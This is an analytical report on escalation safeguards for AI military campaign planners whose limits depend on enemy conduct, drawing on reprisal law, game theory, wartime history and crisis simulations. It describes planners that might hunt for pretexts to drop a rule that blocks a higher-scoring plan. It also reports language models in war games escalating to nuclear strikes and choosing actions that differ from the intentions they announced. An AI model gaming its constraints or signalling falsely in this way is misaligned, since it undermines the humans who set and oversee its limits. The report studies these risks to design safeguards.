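# Safeguards against escalation in AI campaign planners whose limits depend on the enemy's conduct

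## What a conditional limit is and what the law requires before a reprisal

In military planning, a conditional limit is a rule that forbids a class of action only while the enemy observes a matching rule, such as "Do not strike the enemy's power grid unless the enemy strikes ours." States have long fought under such understandings, and ministers and commanders have decided when one no longer held. Armed forces are now bringing AI systems into campaign planning, and a staff can give such a system a conditional limit much as it would give one to a human headquarters.

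A conditional limit can fail if the system wrongly concludes that the enemy has broken it, if the system searches for a reason to drop a rule that blocks a better-scoring plan, or if an enemy learns how the rule works and exploits it. The proposed safeguards are evidence thresholds, human authorization, forgiveness, waiting periods, narrow permissions and explicit signals to the enemy. Few researchers have studied conditional limits in AI planners directly, so most of the evidence on these safeguards comes from game theory, the law of war, formal methods and simulations.

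### Planners in use in 2026

In this report, a planner is an AI system that proposes or selects military operations across a campaign. The closest system in wide use is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that fuses intelligence and other data for US commanders and speeds up targeting. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that about 50,000 people used it in January and more than 100,000 by September, after the United States had begun Operation Epic Fury against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that operation, or about 340 a day.

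Maven is mainly a targeting tool, and software for planning whole campaigns is newer. In March 2025 DefenseScoop (2025) reported on Thunderforge, a system that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit intended for campaign development and theater-wide resource allocation at the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), formerly called the Department of Defense, released a strategy that funds AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes experiments at Fort Irwin, California, with a program called COA-GPT (COA stands for "course of action"). Ukraine is interested too. *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) quotes the AI chief's prediction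 that the advantage will go to whichever side's system has more data, understands it better and proposes solutions.

The owners of these systems describe them as support for decisions that people make. The agents from the January strategy, for example, continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Officials state in the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the network does not itself select or strike targets. None of the descriptions above includes delegated command, in which the planner's own finding would change what forces may do. Under delegated command, a substation would become a permissible target because the software had concluded that the enemy struck first.

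Planning software can largely lift a limit even when a commander makes the final decision. Suppose the options it presents already include substations, with a note that the enemy hit one an hour ago. The commander then only has to approve an exception that the software has already proposed and justified.

### The power-grid example and the four parts of the rule

Suppose two states, A and B, are at war and each uses a planner. A's planner may not propose strikes on B's power grid unless B strikes A's grid, and B's planner has the same rule for A's grid. Both governments have reasons to want the limit, since hospitals, water pumps and heating depend on electricity, but also reasons to break it, since arms factories, railways and radars run on the same supply.

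A similar arrangement appeared in the war between Russia and Ukraine in October 2026. Kullab (2026), in *Kyiv says Russian strikes on energy facilities continue despite Trump's 'energy ceasefire'*, described a brief social media post by President Trump announcing that both countries had agreed to stop attacking energy sites. The post gave no terms except that the ceasefire took effect immediately, and added, "Do not break it!" A day later, prosecutors in Kharkiv reported a Russian attack on an energy facility at the edge of the city. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said his forces had left Russian oil refineries alone for two days while Russian attacks continued, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine halted strikes on Russian oil refineries for two days* (2026). By the end of November, officials were reporting overnight attacks on energy facilities in six Ukrainian regions,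 according to the Associated Press' *Russia hits Ukrainian energy sites in 6 regions* (2026). These accounts of violations are Ukrainian, but even a neutral observer would have had trouble judging violations from the post, because it did not specify whether refineries and power stations counted as the same kind of site.

A workable conditional limit needs four parts. For A's planner they might read as follows:

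1. Forbidden act: the planner may not propose or order an attack on B's power stations, substations or transmission lines.
2. Release condition: the limit lifts if B has deliberately attacked A's power stations, substations or transmission lines.
3. Permitted response: A may then attack B's substations, on no larger a scale than B's own attack.
4. Return to restraint: the limit binds again once B has stopped.

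Here, a release means lifting all or part of the limit. The release condition is the test that someone must first judge to be met.

The one-line order at the start of this section states the forbidden act and a rough release condition, but it has no third or fourth part. Taken literally, "unless" here works like the logical operator "weak until", which requires the first thing to hold until the second happens and requires nothing afterward. A planner that followed the order in that sense could answer one hit on one substation by blacking out the whole of B for the rest of the war without disobeying it. A human staff officer would probably supply the missing parts from common sense and fear of the consequences, but whoever instructs a planner has to write them down.

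The release condition in the short order also needs to be more precise. B's drone may have been heading for a barracks and hit the transformer next door. A breaker may have tripped because of a cyberattack or because it was old. A militia that B arms but does not command may have fired the shell. "Strikes ours" could be read to cover all of these cases or none of them. The word "deliberately" in the second part excludes some of them, but it requires A to find out what B intended.

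### Limits of policy and limits of law

Whether A needs a legal justification to lift its limit depends on the target. The law of war lets forces attack military objectives, which are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. A substation that feeds an air-defense headquarters can qualify. If A has undertaken to spare even that substation, its limit is a policy choice stricter than the law requires, and its government may withdraw it. An attack after the withdrawal is retaliation by lawful means. A's forces must still obey the ordinary rules, including the ban on attacks that would do excessive civilian harm for the military advantage they bring, but the attack can be legal without any misconduct by B.

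A substation that serves only homes and a school is a civilian object, so here the limit repeats what the law already imposes. B's behavior does not make the substation a lawful target. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties ordinarily lets a state suspend a treaty that the other party has seriously breached, but it makes an exception for treaties that protect people in war. States also promise in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 to respect the rules "in all circumstances". To attack the substation in answer to B, A would have to rely on the doctrine of reprisal. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act by which a state tries to make its enemy stop breaking the law.

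President Lincoln's order of July 1863 is a harsh example of the doctrine. It required the Union to execute a Confederate prisoner for every Union soldier the Confederates killed in violation of the laws of war. For every Union soldier they enslaved, the Union was to put a Confederate prisoner to hard labor until they released the soldier and treated him as a prisoner of war. The clause on enslavement is a conditional rule with all four parts, including the return to restraint. The order would be illegal today because the Geneva Conventions forbid all reprisals against prisoners of war.

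The 1949 Geneva Conventions also forbid reprisals against the wounded, sick and shipwrecked, against medical staff, hospitals and hospital ships, and against civilians in occupied territory. The 1954 Hague Convention forbids them against cultural property. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law repeats a finding by the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva organization that promotes and interprets the law of war, that customary law also prohibits reprisals against the people and objects these conventions protect. Additional Protocol I of 1977 goes furthest, forbidding states that have joined it from directing reprisals at civilians, civilian objects, drinking water installations, the natural environment, or dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. The United States has not ratified the protocol.

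"The power grid" is too broad a category for a single rule, because one grid may contain all three kinds of target. Policy alone protects the air-defense substation. The law protects the suburban one, though some states might claim a right to attack it in reprisal. A party to the protocol may never attack a reactor in reprisal. A planner with one setting for the whole grid would treat all three alike when the limit lifts. A's lawyers would want a separate entry for each class of target, so that proof of B's attack could lift the limit on the air-defense substation but not on the reactor.

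### The conditions for a lawful reprisal

The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual accepts that customary law permits some reprisals and lists five conditions for them in section 18.18.2.

Before a reprisal, a state must carefully inquire whether the enemy has in fact violated the law. The manual warns that this is often unclear to the opposing side. A bombardment that kills civilians may have been a reasonable mistake made in good faith, or the importance of the military target may have justified it. The Lieber Code, which the Union army adopted in 1863, already allowed retaliation only after inquiry into "the real occurrence", and warned that unjust retaliation would quickly lead both sides toward savagery.

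The state should also exhaust other means of securing compliance, including protests, demands, lawful but unfriendly measures, and reasonable notice that reprisals may follow. An older US field manual, as amended in 1976, made an exception when the safety of troops required immediate drastic action and nobody could catch the actual offenders. A planner that calculates in seconds could very often classify a situation as this urgent, so such an exception would need strict wording.

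Authority for a reprisal generally lies at the national level. Units and individual service members may not resort to one on their own initiative. British commanders must send a request to the Ministry of Defence, and the Cabinet must approve it. The section on human authorization discusses how such authority works under the pressure of a campaign.

The fourth condition, proportionality, means that a reprisal must be proportionate to the enemy's preceding illegal act. (In the law of attack, proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage.) The reprisal need not be the same type of act as the violation, but a US Justice Department lawyer observed in 1980 that an identical response is the easiest to justify because it involves no subjective comparison. In 1928, an arbitral tribunal applied the test to Germany's 1914 attacks on the frontier of Portuguese Angola, which Germany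 presented as reprisals for an incident at Naulilaa. The tribunal counted six acts in response to the one incident, found them out of all proportion to it, and noted that Germany had made no prior demand.

Finally, the state must publicly announce the reprisal and call it one. A Norwegian court explained in a war crimes trial after the Second World War that reprisals aim to change the adversary's conduct, which they cannot do if the adversary does not know what it is being punished for.

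The five conditions include no rule for stopping, but the manual's definition of a reprisal implies one, since an act meant to end violations loses its purpose when they end. Other statements of the law make the rule explicit. *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law* includes among the customary conditions a requirement that reprisals cease once the enemy complies.

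The United Kingdom included such a rule in the statement it made on ratifying Additional Protocol I in January 1998. The statement, reproduced in the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, reserves a right to take measures that the protocol would otherwise prohibit if an enemy makes "serious and deliberate attacks" on civilians, civilian objects or certain other things the protocol protects. Britain may take these measures only to make the enemy stop, only after the enemy has disregarded a formal warning, and only on a decision "at the highest level of government". The measures may not be disproportionate or include anything the Geneva Conventions forbid, and they must end once the violations have ceased.

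The British statement is more complete than the five American conditions as an instruction to a planner. Its release condition covers deliberate attacks but not accidents, and it requires a warning and a decision after the violation and before the response. It also states when the response ends. Egypt, Germany and Italy also reserved a right to react to serious violations, but in broader terms.

None of these texts mentions AI, but a state remains bound by a legal limit whatever software drew up the plan. If a limit is only policy, the reprisal conditions do not apply as law, though a government can still build them into its planner. Lawyers devised these conditions for a more serious act, but there is a fair case for using them here. The government must still decide whether B attacked A's grid on purpose, and it runs the same risk of getting that wrong.

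### The dispute over reciprocity

In its 2024 report on the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts, the ICRC called it a fallacy to make compliance with the law depend on the enemy's conduct, and warned that the law could not survive the "downward spiral" of reprisals this would invite. Each side in a war tends to believe that the other broke the rules first. If that belief released it from the rules, the people they protect would lose that protection because of acts they had no part in.

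The US government has argued the opposite. Abraham Sofaer, then legal adviser to the State Department, said in 1987 that reciprocity had historically been the major sanction behind the laws of war. He argued that under the protocol's ban, an enemy could deliberately attack American or allied civilians knowing that the United States could not lawfully reply in kind. He granted that the United States might well choose not to do so in a given case, but he objected to giving up the option because that removed "a significant deterrent". British ministers reasoned similarly. In Hansard (1998), the record of Parliament, the government explains that its statements on ratification "reserve our right to threaten reprisals".

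The two positions are partly compatible, because the ICRC is worried about what happens when states carry out reprisals, while the American and British arguments concern the value of being able to threaten them. A government can act on both views by threatening reprisals and almost never ordering one. That combination is hard to write into a planner. If the planner's release takes effect automatically, the same rule is both the threat and its execution, which removes the political discretion that Sofaer relied on. The dispute depends on how often a threat of reprisal has restrained an enemy and how often a reprisal has provoked another, but neither side offered measurements of either.

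The ICRC's objection applies only to limits that the law imposes. If A voluntarily spares B's air-defense substation on a condition about B's conduct, nobody's legal protection depends on whether B meets it, though the exchange of strikes can still escalate.

Bryan Peeler, a political scientist, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025) that states still think reciprocally whatever the treaties provide. Peeler uses the international relations scholar Robert Keohane's distinction between specific and diffuse reciprocity. Specific reciprocity is an immediate exchange, in which one side complies because the other does. Diffuse reciprocity is a looser expectation that restraint will, over time, earn respect, legitimacy or restraint in return. The conditional limit on the power grid is an example of specific reciprocity. Game theorists have studied specific reciprocity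 in detail, and their model gives the clearest account of why two enemies might keep such a limit.

### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

The model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, which might stand for a night of the war, A and B choose at the same time whether to spare or strike the other's grid. The standard payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and higher numbers are better. The first number in each cell is A's.

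| | B spares A's grid | B strikes A's grid |
|---|---|---|
| A spares B's grid | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A strikes B's grid | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, A does better by striking, whatever B does. Striking gets A 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B strikes. The same holds for B, so both strike and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Repetition changes this, because a strike today can affect what the enemy does next. The simplest strategy that uses this fact is tit-for-tat, which spares the enemy's grid in the first round and then copies what the enemy did in the round before. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play the repeated game against one another. Tit-for-tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament and then a larger one whose entrants knew the earlier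 result. It cannot outscore any single opponent, because it never strikes more often than the opponent does. It won on total points because it sustained long runs of mutual restraint with many different opponents.

Suppose that B follows tit-for-tat, and let *w* be the probability that another round follows the present one. If A strikes once and then returns to restraint, it gets 5 now and 0 in the next round, when B answers. Restraint throughout would have brought 3 in each of those rounds, so A gains nothing by striking once if 3 + 3*w* is at least 5, that is, if *w* is at least 2/3. If A strikes in every round instead, it gets 5 once and 1 from then on, and it gains nothing if *w* is at least 1/2. The limit therefore deters both kinds of attack only if *w* is at least 2/3. At that value the players can expect three rounds on average, including the present one, so the limit can hold even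 when the war is expected to be short. It is weakest when one side thinks that the war is about to end. It would be just as weak for a planner that scored its plans only over the next day or two, however long the war was going to last.

Tit-for-tat has all four parts of a conditional limit. Its forbidden act is the strike, its release condition is a strike by the enemy in the previous round, its permitted response is one round of striking, and it returns to restraint as soon as the enemy does. It is much faster than a lawful reprisal because the player makes no inquiry, sends no warning and asks no minister for permission.

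The numbers are illustrative. Only their order matters, along with the condition that mutual restraint scores higher than taking turns at striking (3 against an average of 2.5). If A's generals believed they would gain more from a blackout in B than they would lose from one at home, they would prefer mutual striking to mutual restraint. There would then be no dilemma, and the threat of an equal response would not deter A. The game also allows only two moves, whereas real strikes vary in size, and a side can hit one transformer to see what happens. The assumption that causes the most trouble for a planner is that each player sees the other's last move correctly. Tit-for-tat responds to an accident, or to a false report of an attack, exactly as it responds to an attack.

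## How one disputed incident becomes a cascade

Suppose that A and B both follow tit-for-tat and are leaving each other's grid alone. On the second night A fires a missile at a barracks in B, but the guidance fails and the missile wrecks a power station instead. The two planners then produce the following sequence.

| Night | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | spares | spares |
| 2 | strikes by accident | spares |
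| 3 | spares | strikes |
| 4 | strikes | spares |
| 5 | spares | strikes |

On night 3, B's planner copies the hit from night 2, while A's planner copies B's restraint from night 2, so B strikes and A holds back. On night 4 they switch roles, and neither rule ever ends the exchange. With the payoffs given earlier, each side now averages 2.5 a night instead of 3.

Only B's first response rests on a mistake. It is a false release, a release when the enemy committed no deliberate violation. But B's strike on night 3 is deliberate, so A's planner correctly classifies it as a violation, and B's planner correctly classifies A's strike on night 4 the same way. Even perfect intelligence from night 3 onward would not stop the resulting cascade, a run of releases in which each side's response is the violation that triggers the other's next release.

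The cascade could also start without a missile. If a transformer in B caught fire by itself and B's planner recorded an attack, the sequence from night 3 onward would be the same, except that A's records would show B striking first. Each government could then publish its logs unaltered as evidence that the other side struck first.

Enemies seldom strike at the same moment, and the order of moves matters. *Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001) compares the usual game, in which both players move at once, with one in which they take turns. In both games, a single accident between two tit-for-tat players leads to endless retaliation. When they take turns, though, neither side ever pauses. A hits B, B hits back, A hits back again, and both score 1 on every turn.

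### Why a low error rate does not save tit-for-tat

Noise is any gap between what a side intended and what it did, or between what it did and what the other side saw. A second instance of noise can end the cascade or make it worse. If B's drones all crash before reaching their targets on night 5 and A notices nothing, both planners record no attack and hold back on night 6. If another of A's missiles goes astray on night 5 instead, both grids are hit that night, and both sides then strike every night.

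Some simple algebra shows where this leads. Let *e* be the probability that a move comes across as its opposite, restraint as a strike or a strike as restraint. Let *p* be the probability that one side spares the other's grid tonight. Tomorrow the other side copies what it saw, so it will hold back if it saw restraint correctly or if it mistook a strike for restraint:

next *p* = (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*)

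For any small error rate above zero, the probability *p* stops changing only at 1/2. In the long run, each of two tit-for-tat players therefore spares the other half the time. Both hold back on the same night only a quarter of the time, and the average payoff falls from 3 to 2.25.

The error rate affects only how soon they get there. If they start with full restraint, the probability of sparing after *t* nights is 1/2 + 1/2(1 − 2*e*)^*t*. With errors in 1 percent of moves, it falls to about 75 percent after 34 nights and 57 percent after 100. With errors in 0.1 percent of moves, it takes 346 nights to fall to 75 percent. Better sensors and better missiles therefore delay the decline in proportion to the improvement. That delay may be all a government needs, since a 1 percent error rate would hardly matter in a war of three rounds.

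The figure of one half also assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. If restraint registers as a strike with probability *a*, and a strike registers as restraint with probability *b*, the long-run share of restraint is *b*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 2 percent and *b* is 1 percent, each side holds back a third of the time. If no strike ever fails or goes unnoticed, *b* is zero, and both sides eventually strike every night and never stop.

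In the model, once a cascade has begun, restraint returns only when a planned strike fails or when a side misses a deliberate strike and so is not released from its own limits. A sensor that caught more real strikes but raised just as many false alarms would therefore prolong the fighting over the grid. This happens because tit-for-tat requires a response to every detected strike. Generous strategies avoid the problem by deliberately leaving some strikes unanswered.

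### When the response is larger than the attack

Every strike in the game so far has been the same size. Real responses vary, so in a second model each side answers with *k* times the harm it perceives, where *k* is the response factor. An attack that does 10 units of harm brings a response of 10*k*, then one of 10*k*², and so on.

The tenth response does about 62 units of harm if *k* is 1.2 and about 1 unit if *k* is 0.8. Both exchanges start from the same accident, and the difference in *k* looks like a modest choice about how firmly to respond. If *k* is exactly 1, the exchange continues at 10 units per response forever, which is roughly what tit-for-tat does.

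The two sides may have different response factors, and the exchange grows if the product of the two is greater than 1. If A always answers with 0.8 times the harm it suffers and B with 1.5 times, each round trip multiplies the harm by 1.2, so the exchange grows despite A's moderation. A government can choose only its own factor and may not know the other side's.

A finger-pressing experiment suggests why *k* can exceed 1 even when people try to keep it at 1. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues seated six pairs of volunteers so that each could press on the other's left index finger through a force sensor. A motor first pressed one person's finger with 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. The two then took turns pressing for three seconds each, with instructions to apply the same force they had just felt. Neither knew the other's instructions. Over eight turns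 the force rose by an average of 3.2 newtons, or 38 percent a turn, and it rose significantly in every pair.

The researchers then tested 12 more people one at a time. A motor pressed each person's finger, and the person tried to reproduce the force. People consistently pressed too hard when they pressed directly with the other hand, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor. Shergill and colleagues concluded that the brain predicts the sensations its own movements will cause and partly cancels them, so that a self-generated force feels about half as strong as an identical external force. Both people in a pair could therefore sincerely report that the other had pressed harder.

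The 38 percent figure should not be applied to war. It comes from people pressing with their fingertips, and a commander who orders a missile strike is closer to the person with the joystick, whose error was small. The experiment does show that a conflict can escalate without hostile intent if a side consistently measures what it suffers differently from what it inflicts.

In a war, each side can see more of the indirect harm it suffers than of the indirect harm it causes. Suppose that B loses a substation worth 6 units, and that the resulting failures at hospitals and waterworks cost it another 4. B's planner records 10 units of harm. It then selects substations in A that are listed at 10 units, but the target list leaves out the indirect harm. If knock-on failures add the same proportion of harm in A, A suffers nearly 17 units. The ratio of harm returned to harm received, *k*, is then about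 1.7, although B's staff believed that they were matching the attack. Applying a legal rule of proportionality would not reveal this error unless somebody estimated the indirect damage on both sides in the same way.

A government may also set *k* above 1 deliberately. If the enemy expects half of its violations to go unanswered, it still gains when the other half draw only an equal response, so a strategist who wants to deter it will recommend a response closer to double. This reasoning is sound for one side considered alone, but if both sides double their responses, the product of their response factors is 4.

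### What machine speed changes

Faster planning allows more exchanges before anyone intervenes. Suppose ministers review the war once a day and *k* is 1.2. If each response takes a day to prepare, an incident that does 10 units of harm leads to one response by the next review, which does 12 units. If planners cut the time to two hours, there can be 12 responses between reviews, and the last does about 89 units.

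With a *k* of 0.8, the same 12 responses would reduce the harm to less than 1 unit. Speed makes a growing cascade larger before the ministers meet and a shrinking one die out sooner, but it does not determine whether the cascade grows or shrinks. Speed also makes noise erode restraint sooner. At an error rate of 1 percent, restraint falls to 75 percent after 34 rounds, which take more than a month at one round a night and less than three days at 12 rounds a day.

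Physical limits slow the cascade. A planner can pick a substation in seconds, but crews still have to load the missile, the missile has to fly, and engineers on the other side may need hours to find out what happened. Cyberattacks on the grid could be much quicker. The greater danger of speed may be indirect, because a side that feels obliged to respond within minutes has less time to find out whether a strike was an accident, which raises the error rate. None of this shows what *k* an AI planner would use in practice. Crisis games that confront language models with accidents provide more direct evidence of that than arithmetic does.

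### Compliance in twentieth-century wars

Both models assume that enemies answer violations with violations. James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, tested this on real wars in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007). He reported that reciprocity helps to enforce the laws of war and is stronger when both enemies have ratified the relevant treaty. A draft book chapter in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009*, a set of seminar papers from New York University, explains the data in detail.

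Morrow and a team of assistants studied the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. They divided each war into pairs of states that had fought each other, then scored how each state treated the other on nine subjects, among them prisoners of war, civilians, aerial bombing, and chemical and biological weapons. The scores recorded how bad the violations were, how frequent, how clearly illegal, and how far central authorities were responsible. In the 947 cases with evidence, states complied fully in 41 percent, committed minor or infrequent violations in 32 percent, and did worse in the rest.

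Enemies tended to comply to a similar degree, scoring at the same level on a four-level scale in more than half of the cases and within one level in over 90 percent. The nature of the war could explain some of this similarity, since both sides complied less in very intense wars. Morrow used statistical methods to isolate how each side responded to the other's conduct, and found that these responses were 28 to 162 percent stronger when both states had ratified the treaty than when one or neither had.

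A shared treaty thus affects a conditional limit in two ways. It makes the threat of a response more credible, and full compliance was somewhat more common under joint ratification. It also makes the response stronger once somebody breaks the rule. The legal scholar Adam Chilton discusses both effects in *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's later book. It also points out that nearly every state has now joined the Geneva Conventions, so ratification reveals less than it once did about what an enemy intends.

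Compliance depended on the subject of the rule more than on almost anything else. Rules on chemical and biological weapons had the best record, followed by those on ceasefires, conduct at sea and aerial bombing. Rules protecting cultural property, the wounded, prisoners of war and civilians did worse, with civilians last. Morrow explains the ranking by how easily individual soldiers can break each rule. A soldier cannot use poison gas unless commanders supply it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian or a man who is surrendering. When individuals can break a rule against orders, the enemy cannot easily tell indiscipline from policy. According to the IILJ draft, this can lead to tit-for-tat feuds on the battlefield. The published chapter, Morrow (2014), in *Patterns of Compliance with the Laws of War during the Twentieth Century*, also lists noise from individual violations among the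 reasons such commitments break down.

A power grid could be at either end of this ranking, depending on who can strike it. A strike on a substation is good evidence of policy if only a national headquarters can release the long-range missiles that reach it. If every brigade has drones that can reach a substation, the strike might have been a lieutenant's decision. Strikes are noisier evidence of policy in the second case, however well the planners work.

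Morrow's data do not give the value of *k*, because each score covers a whole war. No one could compile complete sequences of violation and response, since the people who commit atrocities often conceal them. The data do suggest that the typical response was less closely tied to the other side's conduct than in either model. Under joint ratification, a change in one side's conduct from full compliance to none lowered the other side's by about one level out of four, and Morrow states flatly that reciprocity in these wars was not a tit-for-tat process. Deliberate restraint in the face of frequent, major violations was also rare, with only seven cases in the draft, all involving the treatment of wounded soldiers. Retaliation seldom spread from one subject to another, which supports keeping the rules on different subjects separate.

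### The shackling of prisoners, 1942–43

Historians have reconstructed one Second World War cascade almost step by step. On 19 August 1942 a British and Canadian force raided the French port of Dieppe, and the Germans captured some 2,000 men. According to the Prisoners of War Museum's *Prisoners bound as a result of the Dieppe Raid*, a Canadian brigadier had taken a copy of the plan ashore against instructions, and the Germans found an order in it to bind prisoners.

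The discovery did not lead to a cascade at first. According to Malpass's (2016) doctoral thesis on British attitudes to German prisoners, Germany threatened on 2 September to shackle the men captured at Dieppe. Britain replied that no such order existed and that it would rescind one if it did. Germany accepted the assurance and dropped the threat.

Then, on the night of 3–4 October, a small party of commandos landed on the German-occupied Channel Island of Sark. They tied their prisoners' hands, and several prisoners died when they raised the alarm or tried to escape. Nobody has established whether these men had freed their hands by then. The War Office insisted that no prisoner at Dieppe or Sark had been tied, which was untrue of Sark and probably of Dieppe. Canadian gunner Roland Gravel recalled in Legion Magazine's *The ties that bind* that the orders at Dieppe were to tie prisoners' thumbs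 behind their backs.

At noon on 8 October, Germany shackled 1,376 prisoners. The British cabinet noted that the Geneva Convention forbade reprisals against prisoners, but resolved the same day to chain an equal number of Germans at noon on 10 October if Germany went ahead. Germany then threatened to shackle three times as many British prisoners at the same hour, in a communiqué printed in the New Zealand newspaper article *Laid in Fetters* (Papers Past). The cabinet did not back down. According to an official statement in the Marlborough Express article *Nazi P.O.W.'s in Canada* (1942), the total number of Germans chained in Canada and Britain would equal the number Germany had announced.

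Both sides had declared their response factors, 1 for Britain and 3 for Germany. At those rates, Germany would next have bound 4,128 men, Britain would have matched that, and Germany would then have bound 12,384. Germany did extend the measure three days after the first announcement. The Prisoners of War Museum reports that another 800 men were bound at the Lamsdorf camp alone, but warns that figures vary between accounts. Neither the museum nor Malpass records a further British increase in reply, so the numbers seem to have stopped growing within days.

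The people involved communicated by telegram and still felt too rushed to consult their allies. Most of the men captured at Dieppe were Canadian, and Canada held more German prisoners than Britain did. Yet Churchill told Parliament in December that urgency had made it impossible to consult any Dominion government before the counter-measures, according to Hansard (1942).

After reading a report on reprisals in the First World War, Churchill had already concluded that Britain should avoid them, because the German government would go further than the British public could tolerate. In the model's terms, he expected Germany's *k* to be higher than Britain's. He was right about the public. Interviewers for Mass-Observation, a British social research organization, found mostly negative views of the chaining, and *The Spectator* wrote, "We cannot compete successfully with them in brutality." Malpass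 attributes Churchill's eventual retreat to opinion in Britain and the Dominions. Vance (1995), in *Men in Manacles*, credits Canada's government with persuading Britain to stop.

On 7 December, Switzerland proposed that all sides unshackle their prisoners at an agreed hour on 15 December, "without prejudice to the matters in dispute", so that nobody had to admit a violation. Britain and Canada unshackled theirs early, on 12 December. Germany kept its prisoners in chains, whereas a tit-for-tat player would have reciprocated in the next round. Explaining the deadlock to Parliament, Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden said that Germany demanded a ban on binding prisoners in any circumstances, while Britain maintained that troops might sometimes have to bind them during an operation (Hansard, 1943). The two governments had different violations in mind, so British restraint toward prisoners in camps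 did not meet Germany's condition for stopping.

Germany's shackling order remained in force for almost another year, but it was followed in practice for much less time. Guards left the right number of manacles in each room, and prisoners opened them with keys from corned beef tins. New Zealand's official history, NZETC's *Prisoners of War*, reports that a Red Cross negotiator obtained an assurance that shackling would end on 22 November 1943, even if the order remained in force. Legion Magazine gives the date as 2 December and adds that the Red Cross had suggested stopping without an announcement, which spared Germany a public retreat. An extract in the ICRC's *The Shackling of Prisoners* credits the Red Cross alone with breaking the circle of reprisals. That is fair for the German side, but Britain and Canada had stopped eleven months earlier, largely under pressure from their own people.

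The ending also depended on disobedience. German officials who wanted the shackling to stop hid the guards' laxity from their political leaders, and the Allied governments kept it out of the newspapers for fear that Hitler would have the order strictly enforced again. Software that carries out an order exactly as written, and keeps a log to prove it, would make such an ending less likely.

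## How language models behave in simulated crises

The response factor *k* in the second model was an assumption. Researchers have begun to observe how AI systems respond by having large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play governments in invented crises. Some planning software also uses language models. Thunderforge, for instance, relies on them to draft plans and play out courses of action (Drinkall, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, 2025).

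*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which copies of a single model played eight countries over 14 simulated days. All five models tested, including GPT-4, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in rare cases to nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, but later researchers have reused the design.

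### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In the most detailed experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

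In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intended action (its signal) and then chose its actual action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved simultaneously. The models could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers. Payne assigned each action a number, such as 50 for border incursions, 90 for conventional strikes deep in enemy territory, 450 for a tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw verbal descriptions of the actions but not these numbers.

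No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action the models took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in 6.9 percent of their choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Payne also examined 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that starts with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 25 percent of these actions, and after 18 percent of those that were at least a tactical nuclear strike.

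These figures suggest that these models seldom answered force with less force. They do not give a value for *k*, because the numbers on the ladder are not units of harm and neither side was answering a move it had just seen.

The rules of the game explain part of this. In each turn, the side with the higher-numbered action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. If both sides held back equally, the balance stayed where it was. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, Payne's contest was zero-sum, so a model had much less to gain by cooperating. The scenarios also discouraged retreat. In one, models were told that backing down would cause a wave of defections among allies, and in another that failure to strike first meant "certain destruction". A and B have a better reason to hold back, since each keeps its own grid for as long as the limit lasts.

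Payne counted 285 explicit conditional threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27 percent), and Payne concludes that such threats failed more often than they worked. That test is too harsh for the kind of threat behind a conditional limit. If A threatens to retaliate for an attack on its grid, the threat succeeds when B leaves the grid alone, but Payne would count it as a failure unless B also de-escalated.

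### GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline except a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 each had a deadline between turns 12 and 20, when the side with more territory won.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signaled restraint and then showed it. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, while Claude won all six of its own. GPT-5.2's opponents pressed forward once its restraint became predictable. In one game, Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it threatened, and treated its later threats as bluffs. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, the same restraint kept the game stable, and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling in 40 turns.

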